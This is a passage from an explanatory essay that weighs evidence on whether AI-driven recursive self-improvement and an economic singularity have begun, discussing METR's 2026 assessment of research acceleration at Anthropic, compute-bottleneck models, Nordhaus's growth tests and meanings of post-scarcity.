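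Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual productivity gain is about 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic staff surveyed in 2026 thought AI made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, but even at that rate, tripling software efficiency makes research only about 1.9 times as productive, well short of the threefold increase needed. Reaching the threshold would take a nearly twelvefold gain over the 16 points.

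They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration but seems to be getting stronger. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 data points could also hide a much larger gain from the most recent few, so the estimate is better evidence about 2025 than about the newest models.

Ramez Naam is more pessimistic. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he calculates that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, whereas Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be less than twice as strong. Naam admits that he could be wrong and that the data need to improve.

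In a second article, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding AI agents helps to solve many problems quickly but soon stops helping with harder ones. If so, λ may be much lower for a large group of identical agents than for human researchers. With β at 0.3, as in the explosive case above, lowering λ from 0.6 to 0.2 would reduce r from 2 to 0.67. The evidence comes from today's agents, though, and better ones might divide the work more effectively.

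An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if that process eventually needed almost no computation, training would still need half as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, because AI will probably be much better at improving some parts of training than others.

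### Would fixed computing power stop an explosion?

The simple loop with fixed chips leaves out the computing power researchers need for experiments. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) set two conditions for an explosion. AI must improve faster than ideas get harder to find, and researchers must be able to replace computing power with thought fairly easily.

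Economists measure this kind of replacement with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, enough extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. If it is below 1, extra thinking helps less and less until progress depends almost entirely on computing power. At that point, adding AI researchers would not raise research effort, and progress could accelerate only if new ideas made further ones easier to find. But if they did, a fixed number of human researchers could also produce an explosion, which is hard to believe.

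A common formula for combining labour L and computing power K is:

R = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) equals 1 − 1/σ. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks to zero as L grows without limit, and R approaches a ceiling. If labour and computing start out equal, unlimited labour can multiply research effort by at most 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | σ | Most that unlimited labour can add |
|---|---|---|
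| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times the effort |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 32 times |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 0 | 1.00 | No limit |

In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson calculates that if ρ is −0.2, even an unlimited number of AI researchers, however capable, would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. This ceiling would prevent infinite growth in finite time. It would still allow a month of research to achieve what now takes two and a half years, at least until ideas became much harder to find. Small errors in ρ matter a lot, since moving it from −0.2 to −0.1 raises the ceiling in the table from 32 to 1,024. Davidson quotes Epoch AI as saying it knew of no good estimate of ρ for AI research.

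Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how laboratories respond to changes in the price of computing power relative to wages. Suppose a laboratory splits its budget equally between computing and staff, and the price of computing halves. If σ is 2, the laboratory would buy so much more computing that computing's share of the budget would rise to 67%. If σ is 0.5, that share would fall to 41%, because computing would be a poor substitute for staff.

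It is unclear whether to use the price of a single calculation or of a whole experiment. The price of an experiment is the relevant one if experiments are useful only when they are nearly as large as the biggest training runs. If the price of a calculation halves but a useful experiment comes to need three times as many calculations, the experiment costs 50% more, so the same spending figures could lead to the opposite conclusion. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

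The history of laboratories offers some evidence against a low ceiling. The ratio of computing power to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude. If the simple formula held with a strongly negative ρ, one of the two should have become an absolute bottleneck, but neither has. Davidson found this persuasive and moved towards values of ρ closer to zero. He thought the argument was weaker if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models, because those experiments have grown along with the supply of chips.

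Even without a ceiling, fixed computing power could prevent an explosion. Ho and Whitfill examine the case where σ is exactly 1 and computing accounts for two-thirds of research input. Doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26%, and the effective value of r falls to a third of its original value. This puts all their central estimates of r below 1, including those based on published papers.

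If new algorithms work best on very large models, automated researchers might invent excellent methods that bring little benefit until someone builds more data centres. A study by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, the source of the 1.5-fold and 2.5-fold estimates above, found much faster progress at large scale than at small. But developers may have found such methods mainly because they expected to have more chips every year. If the supply stopped growing, they might look for different ones.

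Ho and Whitfill propose testing the bottleneck directly by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. They would also test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a much cheaper method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

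## What the evidence of 2026 shows

AI companies keep their best models and records secret, so outsiders who estimate the returns to research have to rely on published papers, surveys and public test scores. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, however, Anthropic let METR's staff examine its internal data to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

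### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of the information it had access to. Anthropic provided test scores for unreleased models, figures on training computation and algorithmic efficiency, and records of how much code staff wrote and how much the company spent on running AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff. Anthropic refused a few requests for information it considered too sensitive.

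METR's main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that since October 2025 the score had risen at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic makes roughly as much progress in one year as it used to make in two.

METR's overall judgment, which also drew on evidence it could not publish, was close to the same figure. Most of the project's staff thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though some on the team disagreed. They would not have been surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR was less certain about broader, vaguer ones.

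METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration, and thought AI had probably caused most of it. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's tentative estimate of AI's share as about 80%. If Anthropic's pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI added 0.72, and without it the pace would be about 1.2. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

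Anthropic's staff told METR that AI sped up research mainly by assisting people rather than by working autonomously, which is weak recursion in Dean Ball's terms. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that, in METR's view, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR did see some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

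METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, new algorithms, or computing power for training or experiments. It found no evidence of a serious bottleneck, but it was not confident that it had identified every bottleneck, because its view of them had changed several times as more information came in.

Outsiders can check only some of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgment more than is ideal. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would provide "a roadmap for others to go faster". That is a reasonable concern, though the secrecy also suits Anthropic commercially. The largest gap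 is METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the acceleration, which Anthropic removed even though they are the evidence that matters most for self-improvement.

### How firm the doubling is

Anthropic had made its own estimates before METR published. They appear in its system cards, the technical documents that AI companies release with new models.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Who made it | Basis |
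|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | Anthropic, in the Claude Opus 5.5 card (September 2026) | Company data at the time |
| 1.7 times | Anthropic, in the Claude Haiku 5.5 card | Company data, without the newest unreleased models |
| 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | The AECI, with the newest unreleased models |
| About 2 times (1.3 to 3 would be no surprise) | METR | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted |

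The September card reported no sustained doubling. That does not really conflict with METR's result, since "at least 1.5" includes 1.9, which is slightly less than a doubling. The figures show how much depends on a few recent models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three unreleased models finished training between July and October 2026.

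Those models matter because a single jump can look like an acceleration. Suppose an index normally gains ten points a year, and one unusually good model adds another nine at once. The index gains 19 points that year, 1.9 times the usual amount, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. Mowshowitz grants that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change. The unreleased models count against that reading because they continue the steeper climb, though three models from a few months are still a short record.

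METR says its estimate might be too high because the AECI favours tasks with answers that are easy to check, and so might exaggerate improvement in real work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 might also have been unusually slow, in which case a return to normal would look like a speed-up. On the other side, some growth rates seem to have risen again recently, and the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects on real work. Some speed-up seems likely, since even the bottom of METR's confidence interval is 1.5, but a doubling is much less certain.

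### What the companies measured themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic also reported an estimate that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings behind these figures. The company's research may not have sped up much if the slow steps are all in the work that people still lead.

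Measures of code have a similar weakness. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did from 2021 to 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, asked what this implies about their total output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and every result needs a fixed amount of each. Even if coding became instant, they would have time for only twice as many results, which would need only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means something else has changed. Perhaps AI has sped up the other work as well, or researchers have found ways to use code in place of it, or much of the extra code is worth little. Kwa thought the figure plausibly indicated a substantial gain, but others at METR disagreed.

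The most dramatic figures come from informal Slack polls of Anthropic's staff. Those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. In a May 2026 review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

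OpenAI's main claim is that it has reached its research-intern goal. The company chose both the goal and the measurements, and its agents still often needed human help with the longer tasks.

An independent test by Kirgis and colleagues, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), had a less favorable result. The researchers gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The researchers repeated one of the tests with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

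Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, and Anthropic's internal models are newer than those in the test. But the result is more consistent with METR's findings than it may seem. An agent that can build and run any experiment could greatly speed up a researcher who knows which experiments are worth running, and still produce poor research on its own.

Everyone who made these measurements had some stake in the outcome, except perhaps Kirgis and colleagues. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, but according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, those companies give it the model access and free usage it needs for its research. Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public later in November, possibly in the largest such offering ever. News that its research had doubled in speed might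 appeal to investors, but it was also embarrassing, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the industry in September to slow down.

If Anthropic's interests distorted its public statements, they do not seem to have led it to exaggerate. METR compared the company's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public one "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

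Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes its two conditions. Progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, or Anthropic must expect it to be. AI, rather than extra computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She quotes share-offering documents in which the company says it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

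Anthropic's wording seems easier to defend on the published evidence. METR's central estimate is just below 2. It also compares recent progress with the average rate over 19 months, whereas the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, which could have been higher. Yet 2 is well inside the confidence interval, and the evidence METR could not publish might favour Cotra. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy.

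### How much faster the researchers must be

Cotra argues in three steps that if AI has doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up the company's researchers by much more than a factor of two.

1. A model's capability depends on the amount of training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the growth rates of the two add up. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, two in total. To reach four units while computation still contributes one, better algorithms must contribute three. Cotra estimates that progress in algorithms has to be roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and then uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's part in it.
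2. Researchers need experiments as well as their own labour to find better algorithms. If the two matter equally and the computing power for experiments stays the same, progress rises with the square root of labour. Making it 2 to 3 times as fast then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. The help from AI must therefore keep growing just to hold the new pace, and after several months Cotra thinks it may need to be about tenfold.

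She compares this to researchers living ten days for every day that passes outside. The extra time is more useful to a laboratory than ten times as many people, because more people would interfere with one another's work.

Cotra notes that her figure is surprisingly close to the staff's estimate of 12. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second step depends heavily on the assumption that labour accounts for half of research input. If labour accounts for two-thirds, making progress 2 to 3 times as fast takes about 3 to 5 times as much labour. If it accounts for one-third, as Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's spending suggest, it takes 8 to 27 times as much.

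Even a true twelvefold gain might not make the loop self-sustaining. It would roughly reach Cunningham and colleagues' threshold if it came from the 16-point rise in the index that ends at Claude Opus 4.8. But Anthropic's unreleased models presumably score higher, which would spread the staff's gain over more points and could leave it below the threshold.

Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz also extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year. He quotes Benjamin Todd, who projects from Anthropic's data on who leads its research that this research could be close to fully automated by the end of 2027. These forecasts depend on recent trends continuing, and there is much less evidence for that than for the speed-up at Anthropic. METR measured only one change of pace and was not confident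 that it understood the bottlenecks.

### Sceptical readings

Ramez Naam published his case against an imminent intelligence explosion in late September, more than five weeks before METR's assessment. He accepts that AI is helping to improve itself and thinks narrow forms of superintelligence already exist, but he found no acceleration in the public measurements. He also argues that each further step takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to keep progress at its present rate.

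METR's assessment weakens the argument from public measurements, at least for Anthropic. The acceleration is clearest in models that the public had not seen, so a chart of released models could fail to show it. METR is confident that the growth of training computation did not speed up. If so, AI seems to have sped up progress at Anthropic rather than only keeping it steady. Naam's argument might still be right about other companies, or about Anthropic a year from now.

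His point that AI completes only short tasks alone in real research is a good argument against the claim that AI can run a laboratory, but it does not rule out a large speed-up. If a researcher hands AI agents 20 tasks a day that each used to take her an hour, together they do what used to take her two and a half eight-hour days, even though each task is short. She still has to choose the tasks and check the results, which limits how much faster she can go.

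Other sceptics attribute the doubled pace of progress to spending on computing power. AI companies have bought enormous numbers of chips, and models trained with more computation are usually better. But steady growth in computation would explain only steady progress, so its growth would also have had to speed up. METR, which had the training figures, concluded that it had not.

That answer covers the computation used to train models. Running AI agents also takes chips, and a company that spends far more on running them can get far more research help from the same model. Some of the speed-up that METR credits to AI might therefore depend on spending as well as on better models. If so, the speed-up could slow when the company runs short of chips, even if the models keep improving. METR had data on Anthropic's spending on agents, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the gain came from that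 spending.

### The claims that the singularity has begun

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2026 that the singularity had begun. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has been more cautious, placing the present in the "foothills" of the singularity. In October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case at greater length to an audience of economists and bankers in Bangkok. All three help lead companies that sell the technology, so their confidence is not independent evidence.

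Altman treats the singularity as a process rather than a moment when he says it has begun. He is right if the process includes any AI that helps to make better AI, but by that loose definition it began decades ago, when engineers first used computers to design computer chips. If the process begins only when AI takes over the design work, the evidence does not support him. Two months after his statement, the most his company claimed was an AI research intern that works under human direction.

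Hassabis's image of 2026 as the foothills is easier to accept, because it places the steepest progress in the future. But it still assumes that this progress will come. If AI progress levelled off in 2028, the image would turn out to be wrong. The evidence of a faster pace at Anthropic fits his description, but it would also fit a temporary speed-up.

Clark gave his lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), and published it two days later in his newsletter as *In which I tell the IMF the Singularity has begun* (2026). He defines the singularity as a future in which AI drastically speeds up scientific and technical progress as a whole, until people find it hard to keep up. He says 2026 has brought "convincing evidence that it has now begun".

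His evidence comes from several fields:

- **Software.** Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as in the company's first four years.
- **Mathematics.** AI systems have proposed solutions to long-standing problems, including the Navier–Stokes problem and several questions posed by Paul Erdős, and in many cases supplied the central insight.
- **Biology.** Researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find new drug candidates, and drugs that AI largely designed are in trials.
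- **Robotics.** AI can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by itself, which could speed up work on batteries and fuel cells.

Most of these examples show what AI can do, but Clark's definition concerns how fast science as a whole is moving. A drug in a trial, for instance, has not cured anyone yet. Clark points out that research productivity has fallen for half a century while the number of researchers has grown. To show that AI had reversed this decline, he would need a rate, such as the number of useful drugs or materials a given amount of research produces each year.

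His wording is more careful than his headline. He says there are "first signs" that AI may be capable of science at the frontier, and that the pace of science will speed up in the coming years. Those statements are reasonable, but they are a forecast of the singularity as he defines it, not proof that it has started. METR's assessment, which appeared after the lecture, does give a rate, but only for how fast one company improves its models on well-specified tasks, while Clark's definition covers all of science.

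Clark also quotes Vinge's prediction that progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. According to METR, humans still drive progress at Anthropic.

### The same evidence under other definitions

The evidence comes closest to meeting the popular definition, rapidly self-improving AI. Anthropic improved its AI almost twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason. Somebody who counts a laboratory and its models together as the "self" could fairly say that the singularity had begun. The evidence falls well short if the definition requires a model that builds its successor without people.

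For an intelligence explosion, each machine must also be better than the last at designing machines. The staff polls are relevant because people reported twice as much help from the newest model as from Claude Mythos 5. A few more increases like that, measured better, would be good evidence that the process Good described was under way. But nobody has yet shown that process leading to general superintelligence, so neither Good's nor Chalmers's definition is met.

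Vinge's 1993 definition requires a greater-than-human mind. AI that solves famous mathematical problems is superhuman in at least one area, but the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not produce research that experts in the field would accept. AI with such gaps is at best a doubtful example of the mind Vinge's definition requires.

Kurzweil's definition requires progress too fast for unenhanced people to follow. METR's experts had trouble keeping up with Anthropic's bottlenecks, but they were piecing together confidential data in 11 weeks, and the company's own researchers still direct the work. Conditions in 2026 are even further from Ulam's description, because courts, schools and governments continue much as before, even if many of the people in them now use AI every day.

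Forecasts have held up fairly well, although some were too low. Mowshowitz reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz was not surprised by the result. Errors of that size are ordinary in forecasting and far from the impenetrable future that Vinge described in 1983. Clark also told his audience what to expect, even though the title of his lecture, *Inside the Event Horizon*, suggests a future that cannot be foreseen.

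The evidence cannot settle much about a singularity in the mathematical sense. An index that starts climbing 1.9 times as fast and then keeps that pace never reaches infinity. To reach infinity in a finite time, its pace would have to keep doubling, with each doubling quicker than the last, and METR has measured at most one such doubling.

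## Explosive growth and post-scarcity as economic conditions

In his IMF lecture, Jack Clark said that the US economy might be almost 50% larger by 2030. An economic singularity is growth in total output that accelerates without limit. Post-scarcity is a separate condition that concerns what people can have and what it costs them, so even rapid growth would not necessarily mean that hardly anyone went without.

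### Two types of economic singularity

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), distinguish two types of economic singularity. In Type I, the growth rate rises without bound, but output remains finite at all times. In Type II, output becomes infinite within a finite time.

Type I can happen if machines do all the work of producing goods and their owners always reinvest the same share of output in more machines. If technology makes each machine 2% more productive every year, the reinvested share of its output builds more new machines each year than the year before, so the growth rate keeps rising. But it rises only as fast as the technology improves, so it never becomes infinite.

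Type II can happen if machines also do the research. A larger economy then improves its technology faster, and better technology makes the economy larger. If ideas get harder to find slowly enough, infinitely many doublings can fit into a finite time, as in Solomonoff's equations.

Two imaginary economies, Type I and Type II, both start with growth of 2% a year. In the Type I economy, the growth rate doubles every 20 years. In the Type II economy, it rises in proportion to output.

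| Years from the start | Steady growth | Type I | Type II |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.5 times the starting output | 1.8 times | 1.7 times |
| 40 | 2.2 times | 5.6 times | 5 times |
| 49 | 2.7 times | 13 times | 50 times |
| 50 | 2.7 times | 15 times | Infinite |

After 40 years, an economist would struggle to tell the two accelerating economies apart. After 50 years, one is 15 times its original size, and the formula for the other no longer works.

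Steady growth, such as the yearly doubling of Binder's robot economy, is not an economic singularity of either type, however fast it is.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nobody can observe growth "without limit", so economists who test for it have to choose a lower threshold. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), Yale economist William Nordhaus chose growth of 20% a year and looked for signs in US data that computing was pushing the economy towards that rate. According to Vox's *How AI could explode the economy*, no country has ever sustained growth of 20% to 30% a year, and the US has averaged 2.2% since 2000. The threshold is imperfect because Binder's steadily doubling economy would pass it without accelerating.

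Nordhaus started from the fact that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2014, without a comparable improvement in the economy. Production needs information, but it also needs what he calls "stuff", such as labour, energy and raw materials. The effect of better computers therefore depends on the elasticity of substitution between information and stuff. If it is above 1, computers and software take over more and more of production, and growth accelerates. If it is below 1, growth slows towards the rate of the slowest-growing input, and further improvements in computing eventually make no difference.

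In his main simulation, Nordhaus kept the number of workers constant, made capital 10% more effective every year and set the elasticity at 1.25. Growth was modest for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Capital ended up with nearly all the income. Wages still grew by 200% a year in year 80, because even a tiny share of such a large economy was worth a great deal. This is a Type I singularity, since the technology itself improves at a constant rate.

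He then looked for six signs that the US was on this path.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capital replaces labour easily | The elasticity is close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth is rising | It peaked in the 1950s and was about 1% a year from 2000 to 2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income is rising | It rose by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000 | Positive |
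| Capital is growing ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Computers, software and similar assets are a rising share of capital | They are, but from a low level | Positive |
| Official figures hide rapid gains | Industries outside information technology show no broad acceleration | Negative |

Nordhaus used his last test to check the view of Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that official statistics were missing a productivity boom in Silicon Valley. He reasoned that if the statistics undercounted improvements in computers and software, the industries that used these products should show large productivity gains with no obvious source. He found no such gains in the data up to 2014.

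For the two positive tests, he estimated how long the trends would take to reach a singularity. In his simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of all income. At the recent pace, that would happen around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to become dominant.

Those dates are the weakest part of the work. Nordhaus calls the method "primitive", and in his model the important trends bend sharply upwards, so extrapolating them in a straight line will tend to date the singularity too late. The negative results are more convincing as evidence that no acceleration had begun by 2014, but they are much weaker evidence about the 2030s, because an AI that could do most jobs would make capital a far better substitute for labour than it was in any of his data.

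One objection to Nordhaus's theory is that people will always find new work as machines take over the old. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have modelled growth as a race between automation, which removes tasks, and innovation, which creates harder ones that suit people better. Nordhaus replied that superintelligent machines would also automate the new tasks themselves, and might do it faster than anyone could invent them. He admitted that this was highly speculative.

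### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol gave a reason why fast progress in some industries may do little for total growth. A string quartet needs four players for as long as the piece lasts, as it did in Beethoven's time. Factory workers produce and earn far more per hour than they did then. Musicians' pay has to rise too, or they would leave for other jobs, so concerts become more expensive compared with factory goods. This effect, called Baumol's cost disease, also occurs in teaching, nursing and many other services.

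It can hold down growth in the whole economy. For example, a society might have 100 workers, half making goods and half caring for people, and want exactly one hour of care with each unit of goods. As factories improve, workers move into care to keep that ratio.

| Productivity in factories | Workers in care | Total consumption |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 1 |
| 10 times higher | 91 | 1.8 times |
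| 1,000 times higher | 99.9 | Just under 2 times |
| Unlimited | 100 | 2 times |

Even perfect factories can only double what this society consumes. Aghion and colleagues write that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". They suggest this could help explain why growth has not exploded despite a long history of automation. Each industry that machines transform becomes a smaller part of the economy, so the slower industries make up more of it.

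The ceiling exists because the people in the example won't accept more goods in place of care. If they would, their spending would shift towards the fast-improving industry and total growth would rise. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria". He looked for it in American spending on 89 kinds of goods and services since 1929 and instead found a slight cost disease, with the shift in spending slowing consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

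Charles Jones, who also worked on the 2019 paper, makes a similar argument about "weak links" in *AI and Our Economic Future* (2026). People who use a desktop computer now have 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but none of them is 100 million times as productive. Jones still considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but he expects weak links to slow the acceleration.

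How much hard-to-automate work slows growth depends on how long it stays hard to automate. Nursing resists automation today partly because robots are clumsy, and an AI that designed better ones could remove that obstacle. Better robots could not replace people in a service whose customers insist on a human being. If people always wanted to spend a large part of their income on live musicians and human therapists, those services could limit growth long after machines could do everything else.

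### The $44 trillion scenario

In Bangkok, Clark gave an estimate of about $44 trillion for US GDP by 2030, which he said "sounds very outlandish, I know" (Report, *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers*, 2026). US GDP is currently $30.77 trillion, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). The 2030 estimate comes from *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the institute of Clark's own company, Anthropic, and part of a wider project that he directed.

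Korinek and colleagues treat the economy as a collection of tasks and divide workers into two groups. Cognitive workers include managers, professionals, salespeople and office staff, and everybody else is in the second group. AI directly affects only cognitive work. The $44 trillion comes from the most extreme of three scenarios, which makes these assumptions about 2030:

- AI can help with or take over half of all the tasks that workers do, which is about 80% of cognitive work.
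- Employers use it for 60% of the work it could do, so it reaches about half of all cognitive work.
- It more than doubles productivity on the tasks where they use it.
- It does 90% of those tasks by itself, and no new cognitive tasks appear for people to do.
- Cognitive workers who lose their jobs find it much harder than usual to move into other occupations.

Financial Express' *$44 trillion US economy by 2030?* reported that AI would perform almost all knowledge work in this scenario. That overstates the assumption, because slightly more than half of cognitive work would involve no AI.

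| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
| GDP compared with no AI | 1.6% higher | 8.3% higher | 32.4% higher |
| Growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Workers' share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The researchers attach no probabilities to the three scenarios. The extreme result also depends on how easily the economy can add computers and other capital. GDP would be 21% above its path without AI if the supply of capital were much less flexible, and 43% above if it were perfectly flexible.

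Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the research for general readers, explains that the extreme scenario would probably require recursively self-improving AI. Korinek and colleagues do not model that process. They assume a level of AI capability for 2030 and calculate the economic effects, so the $44 trillion figure is not evidence that self-improvement will happen.

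The scenario is not an economic singularity, although Asianet Newsable described it as "singularity-esque". Growth of 15.4% is below Nordhaus's threshold, and Korinek and colleagues note that their model cannot produce either type of singularity in the 2019 paper because it leaves out some of the feedback between research and automation. The model also stops in 2030, so it does not show whether growth would keep rising. The rise in capital's share of income does resemble Nordhaus's simulation. The share increases by almost 15 percentage points in about four years, compared with half a point a year in his data. If it kept rising at the scenario's rate, it would reach 80% before 2040.

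Clark told his audience that growth on this scale would need new industries and inventions. But in the model, faster research contributes very little. By 2030 it has raised the stock of ideas by only 0.6%, and almost all the extra output comes from doing existing kinds of work more cheaply and from adding capital. The researchers call their estimate of this effect "likely a lower bound", and some of the economists who reviewed a draft also thought it might be too low. Others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. The model also omits fast progress in robotics, which could push growth higher.

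The scenario is far from universal plenty. Workers as a group earn almost exactly what they would have earned without AI, so the owners of capital receive the whole gain. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they otherwise would, while wages in other occupations are about a third higher. Korinek and colleagues calculate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the combined cost of Social Security and Medicare, would restore cognitive workers' lost income.

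Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that the economists think the next year or two could reveal which path the US is on. This fits the calculations, in which the scenarios hardly differ until after 2027.

### Three strengths of post-scarcity

Writers use "post-scarcity" for at least three conditions, which differ in how much an economy has to produce and whether it matters who gets the goods.

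| Version | Condition | Writers closest to it |
|---|---|---|
| No opportunity costs | Nobody ever has to give up one thing to have another | Very few, if any |
| Nearly free necessities | Food, shelter, health care and other basic goods cost almost nothing | Keynes, Bostrom |
| Secure provision | Society is organised so that nobody lacks necessities | Bookchin, Saadia |

The opportunity cost of something is the best alternative a person gives up to get it. A free concert still has one, because the audience could have spent the evening doing something else. The strongest version of post-scarcity would remove all opportunity costs.

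In his 1930 essay *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, John Maynard Keynes made the more modest prediction that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times higher within a century, and that people might then work only 15 hours a week. He thought humanity's lasting problem would be how to use its freedom and "how to occupy the leisure". His prediction covered only absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have. He thought that relative needs, which people satisfy by feeling superior to others, might have no limit.

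Keynes was roughly right about incomes in Britain and the United States, but most people with full-time jobs there still work more than twice the hours he predicted. Nordhaus saw no sign that people had stopped wanting more goods or more leisure. People have spent some of the extra income on relative needs and some on things Keynes could hardly have listed as necessities, such as antibiotics and internet access. If the list of necessities keeps growing, an economy can get much richer without coming much closer to making them all nearly free.

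Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) treats post-scarcity as an early stage in a series of imagined utopias, one where people have plenty of material goods but some goods that depend on rank remain scarce. In later stages, people no longer need to work, then no longer need to make any practical effort, and finally can reshape their bodies and minds as they wish. Bostrom mainly asks whether life would still have a purpose in such worlds.

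In his essay collection *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), the American anarchist Murray Bookchin argued that modern technology could already provide enough for everyone, but that social hierarchy and the pursuit of profit prevented it from doing so. He wanted self-governing communities to use the technology to meet human needs without ruining the natural world.

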